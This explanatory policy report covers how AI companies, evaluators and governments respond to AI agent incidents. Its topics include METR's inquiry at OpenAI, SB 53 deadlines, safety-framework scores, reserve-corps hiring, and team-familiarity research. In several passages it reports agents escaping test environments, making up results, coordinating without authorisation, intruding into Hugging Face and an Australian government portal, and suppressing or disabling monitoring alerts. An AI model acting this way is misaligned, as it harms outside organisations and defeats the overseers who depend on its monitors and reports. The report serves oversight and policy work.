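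The proposal has two groups of questions, according to The Decoder. The first covers the agents' behaviour: which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second covers causes: whether investigators can trace the behaviour to particular training runs, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned remedies would address the cause.

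OpenAI's terms covered most of the first group and almost none of the second:

| What METR proposed | What METR's team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
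| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Causes in training were out of scope |
| For a deeper inquiry, training without parts of the data to see what changes | Causes in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, spread over two and a half weeks |

METR accepts that a narrower first inquiry can give the public basic facts sooner. Its own work at OpenAI was a narrow inquiry, and it still took four weeks from the team's arrival to publication. A narrow inquiry needs people who can handle large amounts of data and interview busy engineers. A search for causes needs people who understand how the company trains models, and the computing power to repeat some of that training. An organisation could therefore send a small team at once and assemble a second team to investigate causes while the first is working. But interest may fade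 after the first report, and the company may never agree to the second inquiry.

An early-stage proposal from the AI governance community for the first 72 hours of an incident assumes that the company has the quickest access to the evidence but also strong reasons to settle on a reassuring explanation. Responders would first secure the logs, record the exact versions of the model and the test, restrict access, and pause use of the model where possible. They would keep their observations separate from their interpretations. In a preliminary report, they would rank the competing explanations, state their confidence in each, identify missing evidence, and record any disagreements among the investigators.

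Under this proposal, the company must communicate by the third day, because employees and users will have begun to speculate. It would tell the public that there is an investigation and when to expect news. It would tell outside evaluators and officials much more, but would share the technical details of an attack only with people who need them. Experts would establish what had happened, and accountable officials would decide what to do about it.

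METR's proposal fits a later stage. It needs transcripts and models to be available weeks after the incident, and the 72-hour plan is meant to preserve them. OpenAI had not adopted that plan but followed parts of it. It saved the contents of the software store on 5 July and copied the message board on 20 July. But it left the agents running after the June alert and did not bring in an outside evaluator until ten days after the July alert. The 72-hour plan would also need evaluators who already have agreed terms and security clearance. METR's researchers at Anthropic are now in roughly that position, though nobody has tested the plan in a real incident.

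### What employees may tell investigators

Outside investigators depend on employees who can explain the records. OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's team was Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers the company dismissed that autumn. He had argued inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal article.

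Korbak talked to Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on METR's team, on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt had also drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that let models reason without writing their steps down. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote a similar proposal. He says he shared it with Greenblatt after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it and he had removed the company's secrets.

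On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI started looking for the source. Balesni says the company's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Greenblatt denies leaking anything, and METR has since hired him. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

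OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders described a significant breach of trust beyond anything the three had described publicly. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that the company generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

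The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Korbak says the company told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as The Indian Express reported. Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email, using access she had asked the company to remove nearly a year before. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

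Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. But the dispute shows how much depended on unwritten judgement. Greenblatt was an investigator on one subject and an advocate on another, and permission to talk to him about one would not obviously cover the other. If OpenAI's policies were as clear as it says, the contact it chose still broke them.

The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls the quality of those rules a key early test. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The rules for an investigation could fit on a page and cover which channels to use, what staff may not share, when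 the permission ends, and whom to ask when in doubt. It would help if asking could never count against the employee. Anthropic has gone some way towards clear rules by telling its staff to share information with METR except in listed categories.

### Deciding which incidents need a full response

Few incidents can get three outside investigators for a month. METR's risk report from the spring listed 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from a test environment, and others made up results. An escape can damage a company that had no part in the test, while a made-up result may mislead only one employee, so the number of incidents is a poor guide to how many investigators are needed.

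The same difficulty affects the incident count in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told state investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Losing control of an agent might mean a serious intrusion or a blocked attempt that harmed nobody.

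Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from them, and to impose civil penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each proven violation. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

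The gap between 80 and 27 could reflect concealment, as Bonta suggests, or a higher threshold for publishing. A company could more easily show which explanation is right if it had written down its threshold in advance.

Triage, or sorting cases by urgency, takes a lot of labour. OpenAI has searched millions of past runs for behaviour like that in the Hugging Face incident. Suppose a similar automated search flags 10,000 runs and a trained reader needs 15 minutes for each. Reading them all would take 2,500 hours, or about five weeks for a team of 12 working on it full-time. Most of the flagged runs may be minor, but the team has to read them to find out.

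A sensible team would begin with agents that are still active, then turn to cases where an agent may have reached another organisation's systems, because someone there may need a warning. It could leave attempts that failed inside a sealed test until later and read only a sample of the rest. OpenAI's planned severity levels are consistent with this order, as their triggers include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting around another organisation's security controls.

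However, triage by alert can miss runs in which agents interfered with the monitoring. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, a finding that Bonta cites in his suit. The readers therefore have to spend some of their time on runs that raised no alert.

### How long an affected government waits

Hugging Face detected its intruder itself, but an organisation that doesn't notice an intrusion depends on the AI company to report it. Australian officials said an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for health statistics in June 2026. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he had raised the matter with Sam Altman and that the company had taken "way too long to inform the Government", according to a video caption dated 24 September in Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers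 in dispute over AI risks* (2026). California's complaint also cites access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

The event happened on an unspecified day in June, between 86 and 115 days before Albanese's complaint was reported in September. The government must have heard about it before that report, so it waited at most 115 days for notice. That wait includes the time OpenAI took to discover the access and any time it then took to tell the government, but the dates do not show how long each took.

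The Hugging Face incident shows why separating them is useful. OpenAI took nine days to discover its part in the attack, then told the victim that same day. The whole delay was in discovery, so the remedy was better monitoring and people who could interpret it. If OpenAI knew about the Australian portal for weeks before it told anyone, more monitoring would have made no difference. It would have needed someone with a mandate to contact a foreign government before the facts were complete, a lawyer to advise that person, and contact details for the right office in Canberra.

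OpenAI's new incident plan is meant to clarify who decides on notifying affected parties. Where no law sets a deadline, the company still chooses how sure it must be before notifying them. For every incident, it could publish the dates when the agent acted, when staff found out, and when the affected organisation was told, so that outsiders could see which part of the response was slow.

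## Policies, laws and hiring rules: authority, deadlines and temporary experts

OpenAI can rewrite its new incident plan whenever it likes, because the plan is a company policy. A law, such as the one California passed in 2025, can set deadlines that a company cannot change. A government with its own experts can also check what the company reports, but in late 2025 the US government had few AI specialists of its own and no quick way to borrow more.

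### What companies promise in writing

After a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for finding, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the work. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% for a decent treatment with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest standard. A firm promise scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for governance, another did it for the rest, and two more checked all the scores.

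Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers think low scores may be natural in such a young field, since other industries took decades to develop these practices. But a company that copied the best existing rule on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%, so companies could improve a great deal by borrowing from one another.

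The governance scores cover several of the rules that a safety team needs during an incident:

| What the framework should contain | Highest score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to develop or release a model | 75% (six companies) | Ten of the 12 scored 50% or more |
| A named owner for each risk | 75% (Microsoft) | Nine of the 12 scored 25% or less |
| Escalation procedures | 75% (NVIDIA) | Five scored 10% or less |
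| An executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | Eight scored 0% |
| A management committee for risk | 90% (G42) | The median was 0% |
| Internal audit of risk management | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven scored 0% |

Most companies have written down how they decide on a release, but few have named the person responsible for each risk. Releases are scheduled, so managers have time to work out who should decide. OpenAI's responders did not have that time on 27 June, when they had to decide whether to let a suspicious test continue.

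NVIDIA's escalation commitments are the strongest because they include regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. Anthropic promised procedures for pausing training, responding to security incidents and restricting access. xAI described its response in more detail but left every step to its own discretion.

Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and release decisions and oversees the framework. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer makes the risk decisions or checks the people who make them. An officer who did both would be reviewing their own decisions.

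A score measures what a company has written, which may differ from what it does. xAI promised to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally contains them. A company can also do more than its framework requires. All twelve scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, yet Anthropic later agreed separately to give up any veto over METR's findings. Companies also get credit for having a process, even a bad one. OpenAI's framework ranked second some months before the company's responders failed to tell their leaders about the agents' message board.

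The scorers had their own interests in the results. They did the scoring at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation that had helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third. One of them, Siméon Campos, led the earlier paper that the benchmark comes from. They disclose the link with G42 and publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

At least one of the scores is now out of date. Anthropic scored 50%, the joint highest, for promising in its May 2025 policy to pause the training of more capable models if safeguards fell short. It replaced that policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The study also predates OpenAI's November 2026 account of its safety reviews.

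### California's deadlines

California enacted Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. It is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company is much less likely to violate a vague promise than a precise one, so the fines may discourage the detailed commitments that Stelling and colleagues want. Even before the law was enacted, xAI had dropped its draft framework's specific limits on what its models could do from the final version of August 2025.

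The law sets several deadlines, and they call for different staff:

| Duty | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who has to be available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident | Discovery of the incident | 15 days | Investigators and a lawyer, mostly in working hours |
| Report an incident that poses an imminent threat to the public | Discovery of the incident | 24 hours | Someone on call who can classify the incident and send the report |
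| Send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models | The calendar | Every three months | Permanent staff who follow internal use |
| Review the safety framework | The calendar | Every year | The framework's owner |
| Publish changes to the framework | The change | 30 days | The framework's owner and a lawyer |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the 15-day period, and Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* gives the 24-hour limit. The other periods come from Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, which was written before the governor signed the bill. The last column is an inference from the deadlines, since the law does not set staff numbers.

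The 24-hour limit requires the most staff. If a company keeps one person on call to make these reports, in week-long shifts, it needs four people under Google's 25% limit on on-call time, or eight if each has a backup. All of them must be able to tell whether a threat is imminent, and they need permission to contact the state at night without waiting for an executive's approval.

The longer deadline is easy to meet. A report must give the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August. It announced the break-in publicly on 21 July, two weeks before the deadline. By 4 August, METR's team had made only one of its three visits and had not worked out when the agents took each action. A report filed then could have described what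 happened but not much of why.

The law's deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, so it gives companies no direct incentive to discover incidents sooner. The nine days in which OpenAI did not recognise its own agents would not have counted towards the deadline, nor would any time it took to notice its agent in the Australian government's health portal.

It is also doubtful whether the law would cover the break-in. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, one category of reportable incident is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. Nobody is known to have been hurt at Hugging Face, so the break-in would have to fit a different category. The injury requirement is a weakness for a safety team that wants to learn from near misses, because an escape that harms no one can have the same cause as one that harms someone.

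Sources differ on who must report incidents under California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine says the requirement applies to large frontier developers, while the California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* describes a reporting channel for any frontier developer and for members of the public. A public channel could help an organisation that has found an intruder but cannot get an answer from the AI company. The bill exempts reports from the state's public records law, so the government may know about many incidents that the public never hears about.

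The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. They must evaluate these models and test them against attacks as well. Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice, completed in July 2025, which requires them to send their safety frameworks to the AI Office.

However, most product rules take effect when a product goes on the market. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that tools a company builds only for itself remain largely outside formal regulation, although the EU places some duties on developers before release. California's quarterly assessments cover internal use, so they are better suited to models like the unreleased one that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in.

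### What happens after a report

California's attorney general or emergency services office may pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but there is no obvious federal office to act on it. Mehta considers the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for the role. Neither has a mandate to demand incident reports from AI companies or to take enforcement action afterwards.

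Few other countries are much better prepared. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment also found clear gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises. Because it relied on public information, it would underrate a country with good confidential arrangements.

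The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked incident sharing second among all AI security priorities for importance but sixth for cost-effectiveness, where response playbooks ranked third. The difference in cost-effectiveness is plausible because a company can write a playbook alone but needs competitors and officials to agree before it can share incidents.

Outside evaluators could check some of what companies report. According to Brookings, California requires safety frameworks to include independent assessments. But how much an assessment reveals depends heavily on access. Mehta proposes a measure that takes this into account by weighting every hour of testing:

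weighted hours = hours worked × independence × access

Independence can take any value up to 1. Access is 1 for an evaluator who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for one who can fine-tune it, 0.4 for one with a generous query allowance, and 0.2 for one who can only use it as a customer would. The model's total is the sum of all the evaluators' weighted hours.

If a fully independent team works 1,000 hours with full access, those hours count as 1,000 weighted hours. With only a customer's access, they would count as 200. If a company paid another team and a regulator set the team's independence at 0.5, 1,000 hours with full access would count as 500.

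Mehta describes the access weights as placeholders, and nobody has tested whether they match what evaluators find. Still, a regulator that counted evaluators or hours without asking about access would overestimate how well the evaluators had tested a model.

### The experts a government would need

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) in November 2025, examines how the US government could bring in the people it needs to understand an alarming report within days or weeks of receiving it.

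The researchers interviewed current and former officials and consulted experts in companies, universities and nonprofits. They also compared the government's hiring powers by whom an agency may hire, how long hiring takes, who pays, what work the person may do and which conflict-of-interest rules apply. They considered only US citizens, because noncitizens normally cannot get a security clearance. This leaves out a significant share of the AI security experts working in the country.

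The study sorts the experts into eight groups by what they can do:

- Research how models behave and how to control them
- Test models and attack them to find weaknesses
- Analyse what happens when several models interact
- Monitor computing hardware, modify models and shut them down
- Defend models against theft, tampering and hidden triggers
- Secure the applications that people build on models
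- Trace contaminated or sensitive data
- Check a developer's controls against official standards

To show how an agency might use them, LawAI describes seven imaginary crises. In one, electricity grid operators rely on an AI system to detect cyberattacks. Power flows begin to fluctuate, but the system reports no problems and no longer flags a kind of probe it used to catch. The operators suspect that a foreign state has hidden a trigger in the system. Leaving it on may help the attackers, but turning it off would remove the operators' shared defences during a possible attack.

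The borrowed experts would look for the trigger, check whether other systems have one, and build a way for people to override the AI while the grid keeps running. That work would require six of the eight groups. In another scenario, hackers steal a model that is good at biological design, and the government would need only the testers and the defenders. Because the skills needed vary by incident, an agency would do better with a list of people sorted by skill than with one fixed team.

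LawAI's researchers chose the scenarios from suggestions by people in the field and do not say how likely each one is. The scenarios support having varied skills available but give little help in deciding how many people to recruit.

The government had some of this expertise when the study appeared, but it was thinly spread. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had just over 20 staff for all its work. The Department of Homeland Security had hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, but some had since left. The National Institute of Standards and Technology also convened a consortium of more than 280 outside organisations, but membership does not require anyone to be on call.

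Most of the experts work outside government. The leading AI companies employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, who know the newest models best. Federally funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND have fewer specialists in frontier models, but they would probably be the quickest to borrow from, because many of their staff already have clearances and the centres already have government contracts.

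### Three hiring routes

LawAI found three existing routes that looked most useful in a crisis:

| | Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Expert or consultant appointment | Schedule A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom an agency can hire | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres, after at least 90 days in their job | People from any employer, and independent researchers | Depends on the version; some are open to any employer |
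| Usual time | Three to six months, sometimes a year | Possibly short, but internal reviews can delay it | Weeks or months |
| Who pays | The government and the employer can share the cost | The government, up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, unless the expert waives pay | The government |
| Main restriction | Companies cannot lend staff | The expert may not do work that regular employees do | Some versions limit the days worked each year |

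An assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act is the closest option to a secondment, since the expert keeps their job and their employer can keep paying them. It would suit an agency borrowing someone from a nonprofit such as METR, but it can't be used for staff at OpenAI or Anthropic because the law excludes all for-profit companies.

An agency can hire a company's researcher as an expert or consultant, but the limit on their work may prevent the Center for AI Standards and Innovation from using this route to bring in more evaluators during a crisis, because it already evaluates models. Schedule A, a collection of exceptions to the normal hiring rules, allows a wider range of work. One of these exceptions covers a "critical hiring need" and may be the quickest route, but the government has to pay the whole salary.

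LawAI's summary says that these routes routinely take three to six months, which slightly overstates its own comparison, since Schedule A can take weeks. Even weeks would have been too slow in July 2026, when OpenAI took ten days to contain its agents after the first alert. Under all three routes, though, an agency can hire people in advance and call on them only when it needs them.

### Clearances and company shares

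Security clearances add to the hiring delay. Many of the crises in the study involve classified information, and a Secret clearance takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely guarded intelligence takes at least six months, and often a year or more, as investigators interview the applicant's family, friends, neighbours and colleagues.

An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict the holder so heavily that it is of little use. Some agencies reject applicants for almost any past drug use, while others ignore it after a few years. Experts who already have a clearance may wait weeks or months for a new agency to accept it.

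AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares or the right to receive them, and federal employees generally may not work on matters that affect their own finances. A researcher could sell the shares, but few would do that for two weeks of government work. Restrictions on a researcher's later work could also last much longer than the job.

The government can reduce this problem by making the person a *special government employee*, a status for people expected to work no more than 130 days in a year. Conflict rules are looser for these employees, and they can keep receiving pay from their usual employer. An agency can also keep a borrowed expert away from decisions that affect that employer. LawAI recommends arranging this before a crisis, because ethics lawyers must review many cases individually.

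After these steps, the new arrival still needs a building pass, a computer and accounts, which normally take a few weeks. Assessing applicants is also difficult, because federal hiring teams are often short of staff and may know little about AI. Some excellent researchers also lack the advanced degrees that recruiters look for.

### A reserve corps

The study's most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps, which would complete most of these steps before a crisis. For example, a permanent office in a federal agency would recruit a researcher at an AI company for a particular skill, arrange her clearance and check her financial interests. She would then go back to her normal job.

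About twice a year she joins an exercise with officials and other reservists, perhaps held alongside an AI conference that many of them already attend. There she practises the technical work and learns who gives the orders. Former officials told LawAI that civilian reserves are especially prone to poor coordination, because their members come from different organisations and have seldom worked together.

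In a crisis, an agency asks the office for experts with the skills it needs. An expert serves as a special government employee for days or weeks, at a government salary or at a higher rate if Congress allows one. Her employer may cover the gap between that pay and her usual salary. Afterwards she returns to her company, with job protection like that of a military reservist.

The researchers compare several possible hosts for the office. The White House has prestige but little capacity to run operations, and a new president might abandon the project. The Department of Energy has many scientists but is not mainly an emergency agency. The Department of Homeland Security handles emergencies, but several researchers at AI companies said they would be less willing to work for it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology understands AI but has little crisis experience, and its AI centre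 already has too much work for its size.

An executive agency could start a small reserve under existing hiring powers. Congress would have to act for the reserve to offer better pay, and would probably have to fund the office either way. LawAI prefers a new law creating a hiring route specifically for AI crises, so that managers do not lose time comparing existing ones.

### Standby contracts

An agency could also hire companies instead of individuals. The simplest method is to redirect AI specialists who already work for it under contract. They have clearances and know the agency's systems, but their employer may not have the right skills, and the contract may not allow the move. LawAI therefore recommends that agencies check their existing contracts before a crisis and add a crisis clause to future ones.

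An agency can also keep experts on standby under "zero-hour" contracts, paying them only for the hours they work. It clears them and issues their passes in advance. The government has a precedent for this in FEMA, which already contracts for goods and services before disasters.

An agency can also sign a general contract with several suppliers and ask them to compete for each job. Setting up the contract takes months. After that, the agency can usually order work within weeks, though it may take a month or two. Such contracts are too slow for the first days of a crisis, but they could supply the larger team that later investigates the causes.

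Experts working under contract are not subject to some of the conflict-of-interest rules because they do not become federal employees, but the agency has to supervise them closely. Contractors may not direct federal staff or make decisions reserved for the government, and officials must know enough to question their advice. An agency therefore needs a capable permanent core before it can make good use of contractors. With little more than 20 people, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation might struggle to supervise several teams of contractors at once.

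### Who would be free to come

A reserve costs little when it is not in use. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency at least $5,000, so clearing 60 reservists would cost at least $300,000, plus the expense of the office and exercises. Employing 60 people permanently at $163,000 each would cost about $9.8 million a year in salaries alone. Even at that salary, the best candidates could earn far more elsewhere.

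The cost of using the reserve depends on who covers the difference between a reservist's usual salary and government pay. A researcher who earns $1 million a year makes about $19,200 a week, compared with $3,100 at the government rate, so for each week of service someone has to cover the other $16,100 or the researcher has to give it up. The easiest solution is for the AI company to keep paying the researcher, but the reservist would then be advising the government while being paid by the company.

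LawAI argues that divided loyalty matters less in a crisis because the work is short and technical. That is true of a task such as copying logs, but it is less convincing when the expert has to judge whether a model caused the harm or whether the government should order its shutdown. Either judgment could greatly harm the company, and LawAI itself notes that companies may want to help with a response to limit damage to their reputation or avoid liability.

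Mehta proposes a stricter arrangement, with standing response groups for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Technical staff from AI companies would rotate through the groups, working beside government evaluators and outside experts. Rules would require the company staff to recuse themselves from some cases, and the loss-of-control group would be independent of the company that made the report.

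This deals with loyalty but removes the people who know the model best, so the group would still need to question them as witnesses. It also brings in competitors' employees, and a company might be reluctant to show them its records. Mehta tries to reduce this reluctance with a standard report that does not require trade secrets. The proposal would begin as a voluntary pilot, and nobody has tried it yet.

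Employers' reluctance to release reservists may be the hardest problem, because employers and the government need the same people during a crisis. A reserve of 60 might have 15 people from each of three AI companies and 15 from nonprofits and research centres. If one company's model causes the crisis, its 15 reservists have to stand aside. If the other two companies fear that their own models have the same flaw, they might release only five people each. The government would then get 25 of its 60 reservists, and it might get nobody with some of the skills it needs.

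Job protection would help reservists who want to serve, but their employers would still be busy. The office could plan for this by recruiting several people with each skill from different organisations and asking employers to agree in advance how many they would release. Research centres and nonprofits matter to a reserve out of proportion to their numbers, because they are less likely to have their own models to check.

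An exercise could test such a plan by timing every step from the first phone call until a reservist opens the developer's logs. The reserve would speed up every step except the last, because if the company refused access, the reservists would still have to wait for the government to get a legal order.

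## Observational studies: do people who have worked together perform better?

AI safety teams keep adding people who have never worked together, so it matters whether knowing one another slightly would help them in a crisis. Reservists who met at an exercise twice a year would have that much familiarity. In studies of surgeons, programmers and pilots, teams with more shared experience usually did better. Nobody appears to have published comparable measurements for AI safety teams or security incident teams.

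### Surgeons and their colleagues

*Individual Experience and Experience Working Together* (Reagans, Argote and Brooks, 2005) separates three of the reasons a surgical team can get faster over a year. People become more skilled as they repeat a task, they can draw on what others in their organisation have learned, and they coordinate better with colleagues they have worked with before.

The researchers measured how long joint replacements took at a teaching hospital. They estimated the effect of each kind of experience while holding the other two constant. For shared experience, this in effect meant comparing teams whose members had done similar numbers of operations but had done more or fewer of them together. This method works only where teams change. If a team always stayed the same, each operation would add equally to its members' individual and shared experience, and the researchers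 couldn't separate the two effects.

Teams with more shared experience finished operations sooner. However, a shorter operation is not necessarily better for the patient, and the hospital did not assign teams at random. If surgeons booked familiar colleagues for routine cases and took whoever was free for difficult ones, familiar teams would look faster even if familiarity made no difference.

*Assessment of Team Dynamics and Operative Efficiency in Hip and Knee Arthroplasty* (Cousins, Cahan and colleagues, 2023) analysed every joint replacement that five surgeons performed at one academic hospital in 2018, looking at staff turnover, trainees and the surgeons' preferred staff. Turnover is hard to interpret here because a slow operation is more likely to run past the end of a nurse's shift, so a delay can cause a change of staff as well as result from one. Comparisons of AI incidents would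 have the same problem, since the longest responses involve the most people.

Many heart surgeons operate at more than one hospital, while the anaesthetists, nurses and technicians who assist them usually work for only one. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, used this to compare the same surgeon's results at different hospitals in the same period, which controls for most differences in skill and training between surgeons.

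Patients were less likely to die when their surgeon had recently operated more often at the same hospital. The surgeon's recent operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. According to a secondhand account in Healthcare Economist's *Economics 2.0*, each extra operation at a hospital was associated with a death rate 0.018 percentage points lower there, compared with 0.001 points lower for each extra operation elsewhere. If those rates held, 20 more operations at the same hospital would mean 3.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients there, and 20 more elsewhere would mean 0.2 fewer.

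Some of this relationship could run in the opposite direction, because doctors may send more patients to a hospital where a surgeon is already doing well. The comparison also can't separate the effect of familiarity with colleagues from that of familiarity with each hospital's equipment and procedures.

That combination may be more useful for an outside evaluator to know about. METR staff working at Anthropic will learn the company's log systems and whom to ask about a training run. If the same people later moved to OpenAI together, they would keep their skills and their teammates, but the heart surgeons' results suggest that they would lose some of their effectiveness.

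### Programmers, roles and shared projects

A company choosing people for a mission could look at how long they have worked there, how long they have done the particular job, or how often they have worked together. *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* (Huckman, Staats and Upton, 2009) compared all three at an Indian software services firm, using outcomes such as defects and whether projects kept to their planned effort and schedule.

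Years at the firm were not consistently related to performance. Teams did better when their members had spent longer in their roles, such as project manager, and when they had worked together more often. An AI company might therefore choose an incident commander who has done the job before over someone with more years of general experience.

Huckman and colleagues measured team familiarity as the average number of times each member had worked with every other member. The earlier example of a breakout at a company with a core of 12 shows how quickly that average falls when specialists arrive. Six members of the core join eight borrowed forensic specialists, which makes 14 people and 91 possible pairs. Suppose each pair within the core has worked together five times and nobody else on the team has met:

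15 core pairs × 5 ÷ 91 pairs = 0.8 shared jobs per pair.

Before the specialists joined, pairs in the core had shared an average of five jobs. If all eight specialists came from one firm and had also done five jobs together, their 28 pairs would add another 140 shared jobs, and the average across all 91 pairs in the combined team would be 2.4. Borrowing an existing group therefore preserves much more familiarity than borrowing eight individuals, although the 48 pairs made up of a core member and a specialist would still be strangers.

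The average treats all those pairs alike, which may be a mistake. In *Unpacking Team Familiarity* (2012), Bradley Staats studied three years of projects at a large Indian software firm, looking at where people had worked together and in what roles. Familiarity gained in the same location helped significantly more than familiarity gained across different locations. A manager's experience with the team also had different effects from the members' experience with one another. For a company with offices in London and San Francisco, a year of shared video calls may help less than a year in the same office, even if personnel records count the two equally.

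Familiarity may matter most when a team combines different specialists. Huckman and Staats (2009) studied software projects whose tasks changed. After a change, teams did better if individual members had varied experience, and worse if members' experience differed widely from one another's. In some cases, familiarity improved the performance of these mixed teams. An AI incident-response team is likely to be mixed too, with a biologist or forensic analyst beside engineers who train models, and its task can change several times in a week. These results support including some people with experience in more than one of the fields, who can explain one specialist's findings to another.

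*Studying the Performance of Fluid Teams*, in the magazine strategy+business, recommends giving managers roles they have experience in and building teams from people who have worked together. It bases this advice on an earlier version of the study by Huckman and colleagues. The advice is sensible, but it assumes that a correlation in the firm's records is causal. Managers tend to keep successful groups together and break up unsuccessful ones, and long-standing teams may also get familiar clients and easier projects. Some of the advantage would then come from how the firm chose its teams.

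### Accidents on a crew's first day

The data on pilots concern a more serious outcome but cover far fewer cases. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the agency had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. The captain and first officer were on their first day together in 11 of the 15 accidents for which this was known (73%), and on their first flight together in 7 of 16 (44%).

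These percentages mean little without a base rate, the share of ordinary days or flights on which crews are newly paired. If airlines changed every crew every morning, every accident would happen on a crew's first day together, whether or not unfamiliarity contributed to it.

To estimate the base rate, the NTSB asked four airlines how long their crews had stayed paired on average during one month of 1993. If a pair lasts *n* days, about 1 in *n* of its days is a first day. At one major airline, pairs lasted about 15 days, so 6.8% of days were a pair's first. At a small passenger airline, pairs lasted just over three days, so 30.3% were. The other two airlines had figures only for flights. Across all four, between 2.8% and 10.5% of flights were a pair's first.

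The choice between 6.8% and 30.3% greatly changes the apparent danger. Suppose the 15 accidents had occurred in a million days of flying by pairs of pilots. The million is invented, and real accidents are far rarer, but the ratio in the last row would be the same for any number of days.

| | 6.8% are first days | 30.3% are first days |
|---|---|---|
| First days | 68,000 | 303,000 |
| Other days | 932,000 | 697,000 |
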